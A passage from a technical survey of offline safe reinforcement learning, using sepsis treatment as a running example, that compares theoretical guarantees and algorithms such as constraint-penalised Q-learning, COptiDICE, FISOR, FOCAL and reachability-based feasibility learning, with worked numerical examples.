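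The guarantee on average cost also covers only patients like those in the records, because the proof assumes the same starting distribution $\rho$ and transition probabilities for the data and for patients treated later. If the policy is used in a hospital with sicker patients, or if the recorded state omits something that influenced the clinicians' choices, the actual average cost can exceed the limit however small $\delta$ is.

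## Do the proofs carry over to large state spaces and neural networks?

Chen and colleagues' guarantee needs more records as the number of states grows, which makes it impractical for detailed patient data. Even if each of the 47 features that Gottesman and colleagues use could only be high or low, there would be $2^{47}$ states, about 140 trillion, and hardly any state would appear in the records twice. Learning algorithms handle this with *function approximation*, which means choosing one function from a fixed family, such as all linear formulas or all possible settings of a neural network, to predict reward or cost for any patient. The amount of data needed then depends on the size of the family instead of the number of states, but the proofs need new assumptions about the family.

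### What the proofs assume about the functions

*Realizability* means that the family contains the true function. Suppose the true expected costs of five fluid doses, from none to very high, are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, because too little and too much are both harmful. If the family contains only straight lines, the best fit is a flat line at 2. The learner then estimates the same cost for every dose, and more data won't change that.

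Bellman completeness is stricter, because the Bellman update of every function in the family must also be in the family. In the toy example, the patient is either in shock or stable, the policy gives the drug only in shock, and each block in shock has a cost of 1. The true expected cost is 1.82 starting from shock and 0.68 starting from stable. A family that contains only this cost function is complete, because the update leaves it unchanged.

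Suppose we add to the family a function that predicts zero cost everywhere. Updating it gives a function that is 1 in shock and 0 when stable. The updated function isn't in the family, so the learner has to take the nearest one that is. If the records contain both states equally often, the nearest is the zero function again. A learner that starts from zero therefore stays there and predicts zero cost for shock, even though the family contains the true function. Hong and colleagues object to completeness because adding a function to the family can break it.

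Realizability alone is not enough, however. Hong and colleagues cite a proof by Foster and colleagues that a learner can fail even if the family contains the true values and the data cover every candidate policy. Hong and colleagues therefore add a second family, for the visit ratios $d^{\pi}/d^{\mathcal{D}}$, and assume that it contains the best policy's ratios. This assumption could fail if clinicians rarely give a vasopressor just above a blood pressure of 65 mmHg and nearly always give one just below. The ratio then jumps at 65, and a family of smooth functions can't represent that jump.

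Many proofs also assume an *optimisation oracle*, a procedure that always finds a nearly best answer to some smaller problem, such as the best policy for a given penalty on cost. Neural network training may not find one, because it improves the score through small changes and can get stuck. Suppose a small dose of a drug has side effects and no benefit, while a larger dose works well. If training starts from a policy that gives no drug, every small increase in dose lowers the score, so the dose stays at zero.

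### Guarantees for large state spaces

In 2023 Hong and colleagues knew of only one earlier guarantee for offline learning with cost limits and function approximation, from *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* by Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019). Its method repeatedly finds a good policy for the current weight on cost (the Lagrange multiplier), estimates that policy's cost, and adjusts the weight. The proof needs Bellman completeness and data that cover every candidate policy, including every way of switching between candidates from one step to the next. For sepsis, the data would have to include patients on every dangerous regimen that the learner might consider.

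Hong and colleagues drop completeness in favour of realizability and the assumption about visit ratios. Their data requirement is of the order of

$$\frac{C_2^2 \,\ln(I|\mathcal{F}||\Pi||\mathcal{W}|/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^4\varphi^2\epsilon^2},$$

where $|\mathcal{F}|$, $|\Pi|$ and $|\mathcal{W}|$ are the numbers of candidate value functions, policies and ratio functions, and $C_2^2$ is the largest average squared visit ratio of any candidate policy. The family sizes enter only through a logarithm, so a million times as many value functions adds just 14 to it. The 2019 bound has $(1-\gamma)^{10}$ in place of $(1-\gamma)^4$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ that factor falls from 10 billion to 10,000, although the new bound also includes $1/\varphi^2$ for the room to spare.

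The data still have to cover every candidate policy, because the learner must estimate the cost of each policy it tries in order to adjust the Lagrange multiplier. The final policy assigns each patient at random to one of these trial policies for the whole stay, so the average cost can meet the limit even if some of the trial policies exceed it.

The policy may exceed the limit by an amount proportional to $\epsilon$ unless the learner tightens the limit. Even if no policy meets the limit with a margin and the family doesn't contain the best policy's ratios, the method can compete with any policy whose ratios are in the family. The amount of data required then grows with $1/\epsilon^4$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$.

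#### Linear models

*A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2024) assumes that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear in $d$ known features. Realizability and completeness follow from this assumption. For example, each patient-and-dose pair could be a blend of $d$ types. If a pair is 70% type 1 and 30% type 2, its next-state probabilities are the same blend of the two types' probabilities. Under this assumption, every policy's value is also linear in the features.

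The data need to cover only the best policy, and the number of records required is of the order of $(C^*)^2 d^3/((1-\gamma)^2\varphi^2\epsilon^2)$. This doesn't depend on the number of states, but with $d = 20$ features, a coverage coefficient $C^*$ of 10, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varphi = 0.1$ and an error $\epsilon$ of 5% of the possible range, it is about 3 trillion, ignoring constants and logarithms. Meeting the limits exactly requires tightening them and assuming that the data also cover a second policy.

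#### Convex limits

In *Safe and Efficient*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues allow the objective and the limit to be any convex functions of the occupancy measure, not just weighted sums of visits. This covers goals such as imitating an expert's pattern of visits while limiting the share of time spent in each hazardous state. Such problems have no per-step reward to add up, so the usual learning rule doesn't apply, and they learn the visit ratios directly instead.

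The data have to cover only the best policy, and the ratio family has to contain its ratios. A second family must be able to detect any violation of the balance rule, which requires visits to match arrivals. Zhang and colleagues loosen both the balance rule and the cost limit by margins that shrink as the data grow, so that random error doesn't exclude the best policy. The result is a policy that can slightly exceed the limit. Leaving aside the error from stopping the optimisation early, the excess is at most

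$$\frac{6\sqrt{2}\,L_g B_w\sqrt{\ln(2|\mathcal{W}||\mathcal{X}|/\delta)}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal{W}|$ and $|\mathcal{X}|$ are the sizes of the ratio family and the second family, $L_g$ measures how sharply the cost can change with the visits and $B_w$ is the largest ratio in the ratio family. With a million candidate functions in each family, $L_g = 1$, $B_w = 10$, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 340,000 records, the bound is about 8, on a scale where the highest possible cost is 1. Bringing it down to 0.1 takes about 2.3 billion records.

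Zhang and colleagues' rate depends on $\gamma$ in the same way as Hong and colleagues' when both are put on the same scale, and the real improvement is in coverage. Zhang and colleagues report a rate better than the best earlier ones by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, but they measure value per step, while Hong and colleagues measure the discounted total, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times larger.

The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the behaviour policy. Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating it by counting how often each action occurs in each state. That works on a small grid, but if every patient's state is unique, the estimated probability of whatever action the clinician took is always 100%.

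#### Reduction to ordinary offline learning

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show how to reuse any offline method that has no cost limits. They rewrite the reward in each record as

$$r' = r - \lambda\big(c - (1-\gamma)\kappa\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the current price. With a limit of 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a price of 5, a low-oxygen block loses 4.5 points and any other block gains 0.5. They run the offline method on the rewritten data, adjust the price and repeat. The price comes from a *no-regret* algorithm, meaning that over many rounds it does nearly as well on average as the best single price would have done.

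The theorem shows that the average policy and average Lagrange multiplier are close to an equilibrium, meaning that changing either one alone improves its objective by at most $\epsilon$, the offline method's error plus the average regret. The theorem doesn't bound the policy's cost directly, but a bound follows if the largest allowed multiplier, $C$, is greater than the optimal multiplier, $\lambda^*$. The average policy's cost then exceeds the limit by at most $2\epsilon/(C-\lambda^*)$.

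Capping the Lagrange multiplier can produce a policy that breaks the safety limit. For the toy patient with a limit of 1.6 drug blocks, the correct multiplier is 0.83. With a cap of 0.5, the equilibrium policy gives the drug to everyone in shock and uses 1.82 blocks, even with unlimited data. This contradicts Chemingui and colleagues' argument that a cap changes nothing because a multiplier of 1 would do as well as the correct one. The cap of 5 in their experiments would be high enough for this patient.

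The offline method also has to work for every penalty weight the algorithm tries, and the best policy changes with the weight. In the toy example, the best policy at a weight of 0.8 is to treat everyone in shock, which the doctors' records cover almost perfectly (coefficient 1.01). At a weight of 0.9, the best policy is never to treat, which the records cover poorly (coefficient 90.8).

A second theorem restricts the Lagrange multiplier to $K$ fixed values, which adds an error of order $1/K$. The main experiments use five values, so more data or training would not remove this error. This version is meant to avoid estimating each policy's value, which is unreliable offline, but the theorem assumes that the offline method supplies a value estimate that is correct on average, which raises much the same difficulty. The version that Chemingui and colleagues tested departs further from the theory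 by taking only 10 training steps per round and returning the last policy instead of the average. In the toy example, only the average converges to the right mixture.

#### The LexiSafe bounds

Yang and colleagues, whose LexiSafe method minimises cost before it maximises reward, state bounds for neural networks directly. With $d_\theta$ parameters and $L$ layers, the policy from the cost stage should satisfy

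$$V_c^{\pi}(\rho) \le \kappa + O\!\left(\frac{c_{\max}\sqrt{C\,(d_\theta L\ln d_\theta + \ln(1/\delta))}}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of one step and $C$ is the coverage coefficient. A similar bound covers the reward lost in the second stage. With several ranked costs, the data requirement grows in proportion to the number of stages.

A small network with 47 inputs and two hidden layers of 256 units has about 78,000 parameters. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $C = 10$ and 340,000 records, the second term is about 880 before constants, although total discounted cost can't exceed 10. Reducing the term to 1 would take about 265 billion records. Counting parameters is pessimistic for neural networks, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so the method may do much better than this estimate suggests.

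A bigger problem is that the cost bound applies to the policy from the cost stage, but the user gets the policy from the reward stage. Yang and colleagues assume that the network keeps its safe behaviour while it learns to earn reward. They include a penalty to encourage this, but they prove nothing about the final policy's cost.

The proof also has a gap where it bounds the largest error over all state–action pairs by $\sqrt{C}$ times the root-mean-square error in the data. Suppose the error is 20 for a pair that makes up one record in 10,000 and zero everywhere else. The root-mean-square error is then 0.2, so with $C = 10$ the proof would bound the largest error by 0.63. The coverage assumption does control the average error over the pairs a policy visits, so a proof that used averages throughout might work.

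#### The guarantees side by side

| Result | Assumption about functions | Data must cover | Records needed | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le, Voloshin and Yue | Bellman completeness | Every sequence of candidate policies | $1/\epsilon^2$ | Approximate |
| Hong and colleagues | True values of every candidate; ratios of the best policy | Every candidate policy | $1/\epsilon^2$ | Approximate; exact with tightening |
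| Hong and Tewari | Everything linear in known features | The best policy | $1/\epsilon^2$ | Approximate; exact with tightening and a second covered policy |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ratios of the best policy; tests for the balance rule; known behaviour policy | The best policy | $1/\epsilon^2$ | Approximate |
| Chemingui and colleagues | A nearly optimal offline method at every price | The best policy at each price | $1/\epsilon^2$ if the offline method achieves it | Approximate, if the price cap is high enough |
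| Yang and colleagues | True values of every policy | Every policy considered | $1/\epsilon^2$ | Approximate after the cost stage; unproved for the final policy |

The error has the same rate in every row, so the choice between these results depends on the other columns. Ko and colleagues' 2025 method, described earlier, also has this rate, requires coverage of one optimal policy, and allows a small violation. For hospital data, requiring coverage of only the best policy is much more plausible, since nobody will collect records of every dangerous treatment.

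### How widely used algorithms build their constraint sets

Most practical methods train neural networks without meeting the conditions of these theorems. These methods build their constraint sets from estimated costs, visit ratios or a model of recorded behaviour.

#### Constraints-penalised Q-learning

*Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. The method trains a network to compress each recorded state and action into a short code. Codes for familiar actions resemble draws from a standard normal distribution, so the learner flags an action if its code is too far from that distribution. It then trains the cost estimate $Q_c$ with an extra term that raises the estimate for flagged actions, typically to 1.5 times the cost limit $l$.

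The learner then updates its reward estimate with the target

$$r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[\mathbb{1}(Q_c(s',a') \le l)\,Q_r(s',a')\big],$$

which counts only actions whose estimated cost is within the limit. The policy maximises the same product of indicator and reward. Suppose the limit is 1 and the estimated rewards of a medium, high and very high dose are 28, 35 and 50. The medium dose has an estimated cost of 0.9 and the high dose 1.4. Nobody has received the very high dose, so the learner raises its cost to 1.5. Only the medium dose keeps its reward, and the policy chooses it.

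Assigning forbidden actions a value of zero works if rewards are never negative, as Xu and colleagues assume. It can fail with the usual sepsis reward of −100 for death. If the best permitted dose for a very sick patient has an expected value of −20, a forbidden dose, valued at 0, ranks above it. The rule also compares expected future cost with the full limit, so a patient who has already spent three blocks in danger is still allowed the full limit.

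#### COptiDICE

COptiDICE, by Lee and colleagues (2022), starts from the linear programme in the previous section. According to Zhang and colleagues, it estimates how often the best policy would visit each state–action pair, then learns a policy by weighted imitation of the recorded actions. Its constraint set consists of the occupancy measures that meet the cost limit. COptiDICE gives no weight to actions that never occur in the data.

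The copying step can depend on very few records. The toy doctors gave the drug to 98% of patients in shock. If the target policy gives it to 80%, each "give" record gets a weight of 0.89 and each "withhold" record 10.9. Among 1,000 records of shock, about 20 would be "withhold". If there happen to be 15 or 25, the copied policy withholds the drug from 16% or 24% of patients instead of 20%, even with perfect weights. On a small grid task with half its data from random behaviour, Zhang and colleagues found that COptiDICE reached a safe path in about half of the runs.

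#### Latent safety-constrained policies

Koirala and colleagues also compress recorded actions into codes, but they give low-cost actions more weight in training. Each recorded action gets a weight of $\exp(\beta(V_c(s) - Q_c(s,a)))$, where $V_c(s)$ is the typical cost from that state and $\beta$ sets how strongly cost affects the weight. With $\beta = 2$, an action that costs 0.5 less than typical counts 7.4 times as much as one that costs 0.5 more. A second network, the decoder, turns a state and a code into an action.

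Codes near zero stand for common low-cost actions, so the constraint set contains every action the decoder produces from codes between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ now sets the width of this range. A third network searches the range for the code with the highest reward, while the decoder stays fixed. The set is defined without the cost limit $\kappa$, so if even the safest recorded treatments exceed the limit, the policy will too. Koirala and colleagues leave the question of how $\epsilon$ relates to cost to future work.

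Their theorem bounds the violation by

$$\frac{2c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\sqrt{\varepsilon_1/2} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_2/2}\Big),$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are assumed limits on the KL divergence between the learned policy and the safe policy, and between the safe policy and the best one. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and both divergences at 0.01, the bound is 28 discounted blocks, but the maximum possible is 10. Bringing it down to 1 requires divergences of about 0.00001, and nobody can check the second one because the best policy is unknown.

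Another argument, that the gap shrinks with more data, replaces an average over the states the best policy visits with an average over recorded states. This isn't valid in general. If a state makes up 1% of the records but half of the best policy's visits, an error of 1 there adds 0.01 to the average instead of 0.5.

#### What the theory covers

| Method | Covered by theory | Left to neural networks |
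|---|---|---|
| Constraints-penalised Q-learning | With a separate exact estimate for each pair, raising the cost of unfamiliar actions pushes them over the limit; the reward estimate has an error bound | Detecting unfamiliar actions; keeping the raised costs from spreading to familiar ones; training the policy |
| COptiDICE | The linear programme that connects visits, reward and cost | Estimating the visit ratios from finite data; copying the weighted actions |
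| Latent safety-constrained policies | A cost bound if the policies are close enough | Making them close; estimating cost; the codes and the decoder |

### How cost errors and the price reinforce each other

A simple way to combine safe and offline learning is to train a reward estimate, a cost estimate, a policy and a price on cost together. The policy maximises $Q_r - \lambda Q_c$, and the price moves according to

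$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta(\widehat{C} - \kappa)\},$$

where $\widehat{C}$ is the policy's estimated cost and $\eta$ is a step size. Each part depends on the others' errors. Suppose the limit is 1, $\eta = 0.5$, and the policy finds a rare treatment with an estimated cost of 0.7 and a true cost of 1.4. The price falls by 0.15 at each update, so a price of 0.9 reaches zero after six. With no penalty left, the policy moves further towards rare, high-reward treatments, where the cost estimates are even less reliable. If a doctor could try the treatment, the true cost would show up and the price would rise again. Fixed data never supply that correction.

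Overestimating the cost also does more harm as training continues. If the estimated cost stays at 1.5 whatever the policy does, the Lagrange multiplier rises by 0.25 at every update until the cost penalty outweighs the reward. Xu and colleagues had a similar problem. Their method raises the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions, but the increase spread to familiar actions nearby. Updating the policy with a multiplier on those estimates worked badly in early experiments, so they replaced the multiplier with a yes-or-no test. Chemingui and colleagues describe methods of this kind as either oscillating and diverging or settling on policies with almost no reward. Their own method uses a fixed list of multipliers, which at least prevents the multiplier from rising without limit.

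Training in separate stages breaks part of this loop. Koirala and colleagues train the cost and reward estimates only on recorded actions, using a method called implicit Q-learning, so the policy can't distort them even if it drifts towards rare treatments.

However, the cost estimates then describe a different policy from the final one. When the method estimates the cost from a state, it penalises overestimates more than underestimates. With a typical setting of 0.9, overestimates count nine times as much, which pulls the estimate towards the cost of the safest recorded actions. The estimated cost of a dose therefore assumes cautious treatment afterwards, while the final policy chooses doses for their reward within the permitted range. Mistakes in the cost stage also cannot be corrected later. If that stage wrongly classes a harmful but effective-looking dose as safe, the reward stage will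 favour that dose.

LexiSafe separates the stages less than its description suggests, because its basic algorithm alternates a cost update and a reward update at every training step. It also penalizes cost with an adjustable weight. To set that weight, Yang and colleagues propose estimating $\widehat{C}$ from a random batch of the recorded data, which measures the clinicians' cost and not the new policy's. If the clinicians average 0.8 bad blocks against a limit of 1, the weight falls to zero however dangerous the new policy becomes. If they average 1.2, the weight keeps rising even after the new policy is safe.

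## Which states can be kept safe at every step, and can data reveal them?

Most limits in the previous section apply to an average. A state-wise constraint, which requires $h(s) \le 0$ at every step, is harder to satisfy because a patient whose readings are acceptable now may already be in a dead end, a state from which no treatment can prevent a later violation.

The feasible region leaves out dead ends. Control engineers find it by *reachability analysis*, often called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability after the equation behind it in continuous time. They score each state by the worst violation that would follow under the best possible policy:

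$$V_h^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\,\max_{t \ge 0}\, h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s.$$

The feasible region is the set of states with $V_h^*(s) \le 0$. Under the 92% oxygen minimum, if a patient's lowest reading with the safest treatment is 94%, the state's value is −2 and the state is feasible. If the lowest reading even with that treatment is 89%, the value is 3 and the state is infeasible. The function $Q_h^*(s,a)$ gives the worst violation if the doctor takes action $a$ now and the safest actions afterwards.

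Because the value is a maximum rather than a sum, one block at 89% counts the same as ten. That suits a limit that no patient should ever cross, but it ignores how long the patient stays beyond it.

### Working backwards from the violation

Suppose a patient's condition has five states, and only state 5 is unsafe. In state 1, the doctor can keep the patient there or let the condition worsen to state 2. In state 2, one treatment leads back to state 1 and the other to state 3. From state 3 every treatment leads to state 4, and from state 4 every treatment leads to state 5.

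The calculation starts with all the states that are safe now, $\mathcal{K}_0 = \{1,2,3,4\}$, and removes dead ends in rounds. A state survives a round only if some action leads from it to a state that survived the round before:

$$\mathcal{K}_{k+1} = \mathcal{K}_k \cap \{s : \text{some action leads from } s \text{ into } \mathcal{K}_k\}.$$

| State | Possible next states | $\mathcal{K}_0$ | $\mathcal{K}_1$ | $\mathcal{K}_2$ | $\mathcal{K}_3$ |
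|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | in | in | in | in |
| 2 | 1, 3 | in | in | in | in |
| 3 | 4 | in | in | out | out |
| 4 | 5 | in | out | out | out |
| 5 | 5 | out | out | out | out |

The set $\mathcal{K}_k$ contains the states from which the doctor can avoid a violation for at least $k$ more steps. If a round removes no states, later rounds won't either, so the feasible region here is $\{1,2\}$. With 750 states, the process takes at most about 750 rounds. The process requires a list of states and the possible transitions between them, which nobody has for patients described by 47 measurements. Most learning methods therefore train a neural network to estimate $V_h^*$.

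### Why learners discount the value, and what that distorts

The value satisfies a rule that links each state to the next, $V(s) = \max\{h(s),\, \min_a V(s')\}$. Applying this rule repeatedly until the values stop changing can give the wrong answer, because incorrect values can satisfy it too. Suppose $h$ is −1 in safe states and $M = 1$ in the unsafe state. The correct value for states 1 and 2 is −1, but if the learner starts with 0.5 for both, the rule keeps returning 0.5, and the learner will always wrongly treat them as infeasible.

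*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Fisac and colleagues (2019) with the usual remedy, a discount factor. The *discounted feasible Bellman operator* is

$$V(s) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\, \min_a V(s')\}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the wrong value of 0.5 becomes $-0.1 + 0.45 = 0.35$, then 0.215, and so on down to −1. Taking a maximum or a minimum never widens the largest gap between two sets of estimates, and multiplying by $\gamma$ shrinks it, so each update cuts that gap by at least 10%. Two different sets of estimates therefore can't both be stable. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) proves this property for its version of the operator, and adds that the discounted equation approaches the original one as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

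For any $\gamma$ below 1, however, the stable answer differs from the true value. An unsafe state has value $M$. A safe state from which a violation is unavoidable one step later has value $-(1-\gamma) + \gamma M = (M+1)\gamma - 1$. Repeating the step gives, for a violation $k$ steps away,

$$V = (M+1)\,\gamma^k - 1.$$

The true value is $M$ for every such state, but the discounted value falls towards −1 as $k$ grows. A learner that treats every value up to zero as feasible will therefore accept a doomed state once $k$ is large enough. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $M = 1$, the value is 0.06 six steps before the violation and −0.04 seven steps before, so the learner accepts doomed states seven or more steps before the violation. With $M = 25$, it accepts those 31 or more steps before. With $\gamma = 0.7$ and $M = 1$, the error occurs even in the five-state example, where state 3 gets a value of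 −0.02.

A policy that relies on these values can enter a dead end even if it passes every check. The action that leads to the state seven steps ahead looks safe, and the value turns positive only one step later, when no treatment can help. Discounting by itself never rules out a state that the doctor could have kept safe, because truly feasible states keep the value −1.

With $M = 25$, raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 moves the first mistake to 325 steps before the violation, far longer than an 18-block stay. Learning is slower, however, because each update removes only 1% of the gap. Shrinking the gap from 26 to 0.1 takes about 550 rounds of updates, compared with 53 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

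Other researchers changed the equation. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) uses a discounted problem to bound the true region from inside and outside. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) gives an operator that converges and still recovers the correct boundary. But *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that in a method of this type the values shrink towards zero as the horizon grows. With a discount factor of 0.9, a value falls to 0.5% of its original size after 50 steps, so a small fitting error can flip its sign.

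### FISOR: learning the region from recorded actions

The operator searches all actions for the least hazardous one, which offline leads to the underestimates described in the first section. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, avoid the search. Their method, FISOR, fits the state's value only to the hazards of recorded actions, by *reversed expectile regression*. It minimises

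$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbb{1}(Q_h(s,a) > V_h(s))\big|\,\big(Q_h(s,a) - V_h(s)\big)^2\Big].$$

The latent safety-constrained method in the previous section applies the same asymmetric fitting to cost. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V_h$ approaches the hazard of the safest recorded action.

At 0.9 it can stop well short. Zheng and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.99$ and $M = 25$ in their main experiments. Suppose half the recorded actions in some state are safe for ever, with a hazard of −1, and half lead straight to a violation, with a hazard of 24.7. The fitted value is

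$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 24.7}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 1.6,$$

so FISOR treats the state as infeasible although half the doctors' choices were safe. About 73% of the recorded actions would have to be safe before the value fell below zero. With $M = 1$, 10% would be enough. A large $M$ therefore protects against the discounting error but makes the learner reject states where safe treatment was uncommon.

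Zheng and colleagues had to choose $M$ because their benchmark data record only costs, not how far each state is from its limit. They chose 25 because training worked best when the average predicted value was near zero. They used a hazard function instead of requiring an expected cost of zero because cost is never negative and a neural network rarely outputs exactly zero. When they tried a cut-off of 0.001 on expected cost in a navigation example, the estimated feasible region was much too small. A hazard score puts feasible states at −1 and leaves room for error on both sides of the boundary.

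#### Different aims inside and outside the region

FISOR trains its hazard estimates, its reward estimates and its policy separately. The policy copies recorded actions with different weights, so that $\pi(a \mid s)$ is proportional to $\pi_\beta(a \mid s)\,w(s,a)$, where

$$w(s,a) = \begin{cases} \exp(3A_r(s,a))\;\mathbb{1}(Q_h(s,a) \le 0) & \text{if } V_h(s) \le 0, \\ \exp(-5A_h(s,a)) & \text{if } V_h(s) > 0. \end{cases}$$

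The *advantage* $A_r$ is how much better an action's expected reward is than the state's usual value, and $A_h$ is the same comparison for hazard. In the feasible region, the policy drops hazardous actions and favours rewarding ones among the rest. Elsewhere it ignores reward and tries to limit the hazard. A feasible state might look like this:

| Dose | Clinicians | Hazard $Q_h$ | Advantage $A_r$ | Weight | New policy |
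|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | −1 | 0 | 1 | 45% |
| Medium | 30% | −0.6 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 55% |
| High | 10% | 4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0% |

Without the hazard test, the high dose would go to 60% of patients.

The safety argument works by induction. An action with a true hazard of at most zero leads to a feasible state, where another such action is available, and so on. Unlike the probabilistic shield described earlier, this rule tolerates no risk, so none builds up. But the argument requires the true hazards and, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, data covering every state the policy visits.

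FISOR can learn a safe policy that isn't the best safe policy, because it computes $A_r$ as if the policy could choose any recorded action later, including unsafe ones. Suppose one dose leads to a state where an unsafe treatment gives a reward of 10 and the safe one gives 0, while another dose leads to a state where a safe treatment gives 5. $A_r$ is higher for the first dose, so the policy favors it. The hazard test then rules out the unsafe treatment, and the policy gets 0 instead of 5.

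In infeasible states, the scoring makes FISOR do little more than delay a violation. Because there are only two scores, every infeasible state has the same worst violation, $M$, and actions differ only because discounting makes later violations count for less. At the paper's settings, an action that leads to a violation in three steps gets about 3.6 times the weight of one that leads to it in two. Once the patient is in the unsafe state, every action has a hazard of $M$, so all the weights equal 1 and the policy copies the clinicians. A graded score such as 92 minus the reading would discourage treatments that make matters worse, but it would still not favour a quick recovery over a slow one.

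The final policy is a *diffusion model*, a network that turns random noise into an action over several steps. FISOR draws 16 candidate actions from it and takes the one with the lowest estimated hazard, even when the state is in the feasible region. In the example, that would usually be the low dose, although the medium dose has the higher weight.

### What FOCAL changes

FOCAL, by Keswani and colleagues, keeps FISOR's way of estimating hazard but changes how the policy learns from it. It targets the exponential weights, which can turn a modest error in the estimated advantage into a very large one. If the estimate is correct on average and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, FISOR's multiplier of 3 makes the average weight $e^{1.125} \approx 3.1$ times what it should be. The variance of the update is then about 81 times the square of the correct weight.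 Doubling the standard deviation to 1 raises that multiple to about 66 million.

Like the latent safety-constrained method, FOCAL turns each recorded action into a code and decodes it into an action $\hat a$. Training minimises

$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 - \lambda_r Q_r(s, \hat a) \;\text{ in the feasible region}, \qquad \|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda_h Q_h(s, \hat a) \;\text{ outside it},$$

plus a term that keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. The first term keeps the action near the recorded one, and the second moves it a little towards higher reward or lower hazard. If the recorded dose is 0.20 on some scale, the estimated reward rises by 10 per unit of dose and $\lambda_r = 0.01$, the target is 0.25. FISOR's weights can only make recorded doses more or less common, whereas FOCAL can shift the dose itself.

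Keswani and colleagues prove that the variance of FOCAL's update has an upper bound proportional to the variance of the estimation error, so doubling the error's standard deviation quadruples the bound. The comparison somewhat favours FOCAL, because the theorem analyses uncapped weights, while FISOR caps them at 100 in feasible states and 150 elsewhere. But with capping and a multiplier of 3, every action with an advantage above about 1.5 gets the same weight. In Keswani and colleagues' training runs on two simulated tasks, a version of FOCAL with capped exponential weights exceeded the cost limit at several points, while the standard version stayed below it.

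A second result bounds how far training can push an action. In the feasible region, the training target lies within $\lambda_r L_r/2$ of the recorded action, and its estimated hazard is at most $\lambda_r L_r L_h/2$. Here $L_r$ and $L_h$ are the steepest rates at which the reward and hazard estimates change with the action. With $\lambda_r = 0.01$, $L_r = 10$ and $L_h = 5$, the hazard bound is 0.25, slightly above the limit of zero. The bound can be much larger near the boundary. If the hazard rises from −1 to 25 across a tenth of the dose range, $L_h$ is 260 and the bound is 13 for the same $\lambda_r$ and $L_r$. Keswani and colleagues state that the result covers the training target, not the actions the policy takes in use.

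Like FISOR, FOCAL skips hazardous actions in feasible states during training. It also skips records where the state looks infeasible but the action looks safe, because a state can't be worse than its best action. That combination would never occur with exact values, but expectile regression produces it whenever safe actions are too rare to pull the state's value below zero. In the example where half the recorded actions are safe, FOCAL with FISOR's $\tau$ and $\gamma$ would discard the safe half and train on the rest, nudging those actions towards lower hazard. Training on nearby states may partly correct this, because the network generalises between them.

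To choose an action, FOCAL draws random codes, decodes them into candidate actions and picks the one with the highest estimated reward among those with a hazard of at most zero. If none qualifies, it picks the least hazardous. The spread of the codes is 1 at $V_h = -1$, 0.4 at $-0.4$ and 0.1 near or beyond the boundary, where the small spread keeps the policy close to the most typical recorded behaviour. This is a sensible default except in states that doctors usually handle badly.

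### Monotone Viability Learning

The recursion on the five-state chain involved no discounting, and *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2026, applies it directly to recorded data. It allows for random outcomes by requiring an action that leads into the previous set with probability one:

$$\mathcal{K}_{k+1} = \mathcal{K}_k \cap \{s : P(\mathcal{K}_k \mid s, a) = 1 \text{ for some } a\}.$$

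The convergence theorem states that the sets shrink towards the feasible region and that their intersection equals that region. It assumes that the set of currently safe states is closed, that the set of actions is closed and bounded, and that outcome probabilities change continuously with the state and action.

The assumption about actions matters because being able to stay safe for any finite number of steps does not guarantee being able to stay safe for ever. For example, a state might have infinitely many actions, where action $n$ guarantees exactly $n$ safe steps and then a violation. The state remains after every round because some action always lasts long enough, but no action stays safe for ever. If the set of actions is closed and bounded and outcomes are continuous, any state that remains after every round has at least one action that works for every finite horizon. A set of 25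 doses satisfies the condition automatically because it is finite.

#### What the data can recover

With recorded data, the learner can't test every action. Instead, in each round it labels a record 1 if the step caused no violation and the next state was in the previous round's set, and 0 otherwise. A network estimates the share of recorded actions in each state that are labeled 1, and the state stays in the set if that share is at least $p_{\min}$, which is 0.1 in the experiments. Because the labels are 0 or 1 in every round, they don't shrink with distance from a violation as discounted values do.

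The learner can remove a wrongly kept state in a later round, but it never restores a wrongly removed one, and that removal can leave other states with no safe continuation. To guard against wrongful removal, the method keeps any recorded state that was followed by $k$ safe steps, for example in a patient's record, until at least round $k$.

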